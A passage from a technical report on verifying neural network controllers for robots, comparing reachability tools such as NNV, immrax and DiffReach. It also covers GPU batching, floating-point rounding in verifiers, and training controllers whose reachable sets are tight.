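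Lin and colleagues compared their method with the verification tool NNV on a simplified rover with three state variables and a ReLU controller with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. They measured the volume of the backward reachable tube:

| Horizon | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi (m²·rad) | 27.4 | 39.9 | 58.1 | 82.8 | 115.3 |
| NNV (m²·rad) | 50.9 | 94.9 | 162.2 | 260.9 | 365.3 |
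| NNV relative to Hamilton-Jacobi | 1.86 | 2.38 | 2.79 | 3.15 | 3.17 |

NNV's sets grow faster because it encloses them in a box after every step. The grid method doesn't restrict sets to a particular type of shape, so it avoids the wrapping effect and can represent curved sets and sets with several pieces. However, the solver approximates V on a finite grid, so the result is a strict guarantee only if the analysis also bounds the discretization error.

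NNV computed backward sets by running a forward analysis with time reversed. This doesn't require inverting the network if the controller updates continuously, because the state then follows dx/dt = h(x), and changing the sign of h makes the system retrace its path. The method fails for discrete-time loops and for controllers that hold their output between readings, because the current control then depends on an earlier state that the analysis hasn't yet computed.

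The number of state variables is the main limit on the Hamilton-Jacobi approach. In the comparison with NNV, the grid had 100 points per variable, or a million in total, and α,β-CROWN took about 17 seconds to bound the controller. In the full rover test, the estimation error also depended on time, adding a fourth axis of 100 points. Computing the bounds then took about 30 minutes, roughly 100 times as long, though for a different network. At the same resolution, a quadrotor with six state variables would need 10¹² grid points, and storing four bytes for each would take 4 terabytes. Lin and colleagues suggest learning-based methods for scaling further, but these would need their own guarantees.

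For three state variables, the grid method gave tighter bounds than NNV and ran faster. It took about 27 seconds, including 10 seconds to solve for V, while NNV took about 15 minutes. However, NNV ran on 24 CPU cores and the grid method ran on a GPU, so some of the difference in time may be due to the hardware.

Runtimes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, need similar care. Its benchmarks for neural network controllers include TORA and an adaptive cruise controller. A tool's runtime depends on settings such as step size, polynomial degree and number of cells, which its developers can tune to each benchmark. The tools' guarantees can also differ, since enclosing the continuous motion is harder than checking only the sampling times.

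## Parallel hardware and controllers trained to be verified

Once an analysis has divided a region into cells, it can bound each cell independently. A graphics processor (GPU) can therefore bound many cells at once, since it applies the same operation to thousands of numbers simultaneously. The program stores the cells as rows of a matrix, so one multiplication by a layer's weights moves every cell through the layer. The time steps still have to run in order, because each one starts from the result of the last.

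### Which methods run well in a batch

Interval propagation and CROWN apply the same sequence of operations to every cell. Even choosing between two slopes for the line below a ReLU needs no branch, because the GPU can compute both and keep one. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) compares Luna with auto_LiRPA, an existing CROWN library, on benchmarks that include ACAS Xu, LinearizeNN and cersyve. Some runs timed out on a CPU, but every run finished on a GPU. The two tools' bounds were about equally wide, and Luna was faster on every GPU run.

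General solvers for linear programs are poorly suited to GPUs. They iterate until the answer meets a tolerance, and the number of iterations differs from cell to cell, so a batch takes as long as its slowest cell. A mixed-integer solver also builds a search tree that grows differently for each cell. Both kinds of solver can process several cells in parallel, one per CPU core, but a desktop computer has few cores.

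More specialized optimization methods can use the hardware better. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) reports formal guarantees for systems with up to 168 state variables, control rates of up to 67 updates per second, and problems with about 200,000 decision variables. These maxima may come from different systems.

The splitting strategy also affects how much of a GPU is used. Greedy splitting cuts one cell and needs the result before choosing the next, which leaves most of the GPU idle. A uniform grid uses more cells than necessary, but all of them are available at the start. ReachLipBnB compromises between the two with rounds of up to 512 cells.

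### Interval bounds with immrax

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024) rebuilt their interval method as *immrax*, a toolbox in JAX, a Python framework for numerical computing. JAX can take a function written for one input and compile it, apply it to a batch, or compute its derivatives. immrax adds a transformation that turns the function into an inclusion function by replacing every operation with its interval version. Because these transformations can be combined, users can run a batched and differentiable analysis with code written for a single state.

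They tested the toolbox on a vehicle model with four state variables and a neural controller, dividing each variable's range into one to six pieces. The older tool in the comparison, ReachMM, uses a similar interval method:

| Cells | ReachMM, CPU (s) | immrax, CPU (s) | immrax, GPU (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| 16 | 0.690 | 0.143 | 0.021 |
| 81 | 3.44 | 0.627 | 0.031 |
| 256 | 11.0 | 1.44 | 0.049 |
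| 625 | 27.1 | 4.60 | 0.095 |
| 1,296 | 55.8 | 11.1 | 0.198 |

With 1,296 cells, the compiled CPU version was 5 times as fast as ReachMM, and the GPU version was 56 times as fast as the compiled CPU version. A single cell took longer on the GPU than on the CPU, because one cell leaves most of the GPU unused. Going from 1 cell to 16 added only 16% to the GPU's runtime. But from 625 cells to 1,296, the runtime doubled along with the number of cells, so the GPU was probably full by then.

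At that point each cell took about 0.15 milliseconds. If the work per cell stayed the same, a grid that splits each variable into six pieces would take 7 seconds for six state variables and almost four days for twelve. The GPU therefore makes grids practical for only a few more variables.

These runtimes exclude compilation, which can take longer than the analysis. When Harapanahalli and colleagues used the toolbox to optimize the control of a pendulum, setup and compilation took 148 seconds and the optimization took 2.6 seconds. Compiling is therefore worthwhile mainly when the same analysis runs many times.

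### Taylor models of a fixed size

Taylor models, which describe the state as a polynomial plus an error interval, keep the relationships between state variables that interval methods lose. But GPUs work best on arrays whose size is known in advance, and the number of terms in the polynomial can vary. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Keyi Shen and Glen Chou fix the size by restricting the polynomial to a linear form:

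x = c + Az + r, with r in a box I.

Here z contains n scaled state variables and the time since the current step began. An optional term adds the product of time and each entry of z to capture some curvature. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, A has 156 entries and the optional term has another 156, while a full set of second-degree terms would need 1,092. Shen and Chou call the tool DiffReach.

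The linear form also makes it possible to combine Taylor models with CROWN. A linear Taylor model amounts to a lower and an upper affine bound with the same slope, whereas CROWN's two bounds usually have different slopes. DiffReach therefore forces CROWN to use one slope for both, which can cost accuracy. In the one-neuron example on [−1, 2], giving both lines around the ReLU the chord's slope yields

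x(t+1) = (2/3)x + r, with r between −1/3 and 0.

The next state then lies in [−1, 4/3], the same range as with a zonotope but looser than the exact range [−1, 1] that CROWN's area rule gave. But the result is another Taylor model, so the next step can start from it directly and use the dependence it preserves between the new state and the old one.

CROWN needs a box as its input region, and a Taylor model generally describes a slanted set. Some earlier tools put a box around the Taylor model first, which discards the slant. DiffReach instead runs CROWN on the network π(c + Az + r), with z and r as the inputs. Both range over boxes, and the map from z and r to the state acts as an extra first layer. DRIP bounds a network over a polytope in a similar way, but with an input for every vertex.

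For a continuous-time plant, DiffReach bounds the controller and then the motion in each control period, as other Taylor-model tools do. A batch can consist of cells, different starting sets, or candidate plans for a robot.

### What DiffReach gains in speed and accuracy

Shen and Chou ran all their tests on one RTX 4090 GPU. DiffReach's hundredfold speed-up over CROWN came from a test with 128 random starting sets and a learned model with three hidden layers of 96 neurons. Much of the speed-up probably comes from DiffReach computing the ten steps one at a time, while the CROWN baseline computed them jointly. CROWN's operation count grows with the square of the number of layers, so computing all ten sets jointly takes nearly 40 times as many operations as ten single steps. The GPU can't explain the whole speed-up, because the CROWN baseline also supported GPUs.

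On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, immrax's sets stayed much looser than DiffReach's even after Shen and Chou cut each starting set into 64 cells. Splitting worked better with DiffReach:

| Test | Setting | Size of the set | Runtime (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement test | No splitting | volume 91.9 | 0.0021 |
| Refinement test | 8 cells | volume 27.6 | 0.0048 |
| Refinement test | 20 gradient steps | volume 18.2 | 0.108 |
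| Arm with 10 joints | No splitting | 0.84 × 1.23 | 0.053 |
| Arm with 10 joints | 64 cells | 0.81 × 0.98 | 0.119 |
| Arm with 10 joints | 512 cells | 0.74 × 0.90 | 0.385 |
| Arm with 10 joints | 100,000 samples | 0.48 × 0.63 | 1.094 |

In the refinement test, using eight cells instead of one reduced the volume by 70% and took 2.3 times as long. For the arm, the table gives the range of positions that the tip can reach. The arm's model has 40 state variables, and 512 cells are only enough to halve the ranges of nine of them. The resulting box was still about one and a half times as wide in each direction as the box around the samples. Some of that difference may come from reachable states that the samples missed.

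The number of state variables affected the runtime little. Computing 100 steps took 0.140 seconds for one quadrotor and 0.198 seconds for a group of six coupled quadrotors, which has 72 state variables. The computed position ranges for the group were on average 1.37 times as wide as the sampled ones.

Reachable sets are harder to bound over long horizons. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon up to fivefold for a quadrotor with a neural controller, 42% of the trajectories produced infinitely large sets, the same failure they found with immrax. Splitting the starting set into eight cells along roll, pitch and yaw lowered this to 24%. Among the trajectories with finite sets, it also reduced the median volume at the longest horizon from 18.6 to 6.2 times the sampled volume.

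### Rounding errors

The proofs behind all these bounds assume real numbers, but processors use floating-point numbers, which hold about 7 significant digits in single precision and 16 in double precision. Every operation rounds its result to the nearest floating-point number. A processor that kept only three digits would add 1.00 and 0.004 and store 1.00. If this sum is the upper limit on a robot's position and an obstacle begins at 1.002, the computed set misses the obstacle even though the robot can hit it. Outward rounding prevents this by rounding every upper limit up, here to 1.01, and every lower limit down.

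Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, produced such failures in real verifiers. They adjusted an image's brightness until MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier, could only just prove that no small change would alter its classification. They then took the permitted change that came closest to causing a misclassification and varied it at random by about 10⁻⁷. The network misclassified some of the resulting images, although the verifier had ruled out any such misclassification. They also constructed a network for which CROWN gave a wrong result. The errors depended on the implementation, since the same weights gave slightly different outputs on a CPU and a GPU.

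*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) distinguishes rounding in the verifier from rounding in the network as it runs. Outward rounding accounts for the verifier's errors, but a complete proof must also account for the network's. According to the paper, a network run in floating-point arithmetic is not a Lipschitz function, because its output changes in small jumps. Strictly speaking, the Lipschitz constant in ReachLipBnB therefore applies to the ideal network and not to the program on the robot.

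Some tools do account for rounding. DeepPoly, which computes linear bounds much as CROWN does, can add a rounding term for every operation. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) uses PyInterval, a library whose intervals contain the exact result despite rounding. Another certifier calculates with exact fractions, but is too slow for large networks. *OVERT* adds a safety margin to its bounds on the plant, but then uses an ordinary mixed-integer solver, which introduces its own rounding errors. Harapanahalli and colleagues state that immrax does not bound rounding errors. In continuous time, immrax also integrates its bounds numerically, and the integration error would need a separate bound. Shen and Chou do not discuss rounding errors for DiffReach.

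For a robot, the rounding error is usually small. Adding 1,000 positive numbers in single precision gives a relative error of at most about 0.006%, or 0.6 millimetres in 10 metres. A proof that leaves several centimetres between the robot and the obstacle probably still holds, unless the closed loop amplifies the error over many steps. A rigorous proof would have to bound the accumulated error.

### A reachable set in the training loss

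Faster hardware makes it practical to bound a difficult controller many times. Engineers can instead train a controller that is easier to bound. Two controllers can behave identically and still differ in how tightly CROWN bounds them. For example, take the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) with states in [1, 2] and the controller

u = −0.5·max(0, x) + w·max(0, x − 1.5) − w·max(0, x − 1.5).

The last two terms cancel, so w has no effect on the motion. But CROWN relaxes the two neurons separately, so for w between 0 and 1 it bounds the next state by [0.5 − 0.5w, 1], while the true range is [0.5, 1]. The computed range has width 0.5 + 0.5w. Gradient descent on this width lowers w to 0, which makes the bound exact without changing the controller's behaviour.

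Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett apply this idea to whole trajectories in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*. In every training iteration, they compute one CROWN box per time step and minimize a weighted sum of terms. One term measures the distance from the center of each box to the goal, and others reward overlap with the goal and penalize overlap with obstacles. The term that rewards tight bounds is the total volume of the boxes,

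L_vol = Σₜ Πᵢ (upper limit of xᵢ at time t − lower limit of xᵢ at time t).

CROWN's bounds are explicit functions of the network's weights, so automatic differentiation can compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. An earlier method estimated these derivatives numerically. Training a controller for an oscillator took 187.6 seconds with that method and 44.5 seconds with the CROWN loss.

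To isolate the effect of the volume term, Chaudhury and colleagues trained two controllers for a ground robot, one with a weight of 4 on that term and one with a weight of 0.05. The robot followed almost the same path under both, but the boxes were much tighter with the larger weight. The tighter boxes required no extra computation during verification, since both controllers went through the same one-step analysis.

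Another loss term encourages the boxes to stop moving near the goal. With this term, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, which proves that a robot in the step 22 box never leaves it. But that box measures 5.5 by 1.0 and the goal is a square of side 1, so this does not prove that the robot stays at the goal. On a quadrotor model with six state variables, the boxes cleared both obstacles for all 20 steps without splitting. Penalties alone can't guarantee such a result, so the trained controller still needs a final check.

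Chaudhury and colleagues do not report verification times or compare their controllers with conventionally trained ones. In the ReachLipBnB experiment, retraining cut the runtime by about a fifth at the tightest tolerance, which gives some indication of the possible saving.

Shen and Chou add a similar term to an ordinary training loss:

L = L_task + λ·log(1 + V),

where L_task measures prediction or tracking errors, V is the sum of the widths of all the boxes, and λ sets the weight of the second term. A sum has an advantage over a product here, because a box that is extremely thin in one variable has a small volume however wide it is in the others. Early in training, the sets can become so large that the gradients are useless. Shen and Chou therefore start with a single time step and gradually lengthen the horizon.

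### Training from backward reachable sets

In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) use reachable sets to define where the network should steer. They start with a planned trajectory that reaches the target and avoids the obstacles, then compute a chain of zonotopes around this trajectory, working backward from the target. Every state in one zonotope has an admissible control that leads into the next under every disturbance. In this report's terms, the zonotopes under-approximate backreachable sets. They do not depend on the network, so Xu and colleagues can compute them before training.

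The network then has to learn a suitable control for each state. For every time step, Xu and colleagues sample 100 states from the zonotope, 60 of them near its boundary, where steering is hardest. To compute the loss, they express the next state as a combination of the next zonotope's generators. The state is inside that zonotope if all the coefficients lie between −1 and 1, and the loss adds an extra penalty when any coefficient falls outside this range. The zonotopes in the loss are slightly smaller than the safe ones, to leave room for disturbances.

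They trained controllers for a simple car model with three starting points, each in 7 to 9 minutes. In simulation, all 1,000 runs from each starting region avoided the obstacles and reached the target, with random disturbances up to three times as large as the problem specified. From these runs they derive a statistical guarantee that a new run succeeds with 99.9% confidence, if its starting state and disturbances come from the same distributions as in the test. This guarantee is weaker than a reachability proof because, as in the lunar rover simulations, random disturbances seldom combine in the worst possible way.

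Xu and colleagues chose the statistical test because they consider reachability tools impractical over so many time steps. However, their zonotopes could make a proof easier. The proof would only need to show, for each time step separately, that the network moves every state in one zonotope into the next despite the disturbance. Errors would then not accumulate, and a GPU could check all the steps in one batch. Xu and colleagues did not attempt this, and the proof would fail if even a few states ended up outside the next zonotope.

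### Whether the retrained controller performs worse

Training for verification produces a new controller, which may do its job worse than the original. The safety proof covers only the new controller, so it doesn't help engineers who have to keep the original, for instance because a supplier won't let them change it.

Shen and Chou compared conventional and certified training on 1,000 random starting sets, for a quadrotor and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped object. Certified training made prediction and tracking only slightly worse, and it made the reachable sets much tighter. When disturbances were large, planning with the certified models and their reachable sets succeeded more often than ordinary planning with conventional models, especially on the quadrotor. Part of this gain comes from the planner, which rejects plans whose reachable sets are unsafe.

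Xu and colleagues compared their network with an optimization-based controller that uses the same backward sets. From one starting point just outside the first zonotope, the optimization-based controller found no admissible control that led into the next zonotope, but the network reached the target. This is a single case, and inside the zonotopes the optimization-based controller has a guarantee that the network lacks.

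The objection is more serious when the trained network is a model of the robot instead of its controller. Unlike changing a controller, changing a model doesn't change how the robot moves, so a model that is easy to bound can have a tight reachable set that doesn't contain the robot's actual state. Shen and Chou compared their sets with samples from the true dynamics and found that they closely overlapped. Their guarantee still applies only to the learned model, and they suggest enlarging the sets by a calibrated bound on the model's error.
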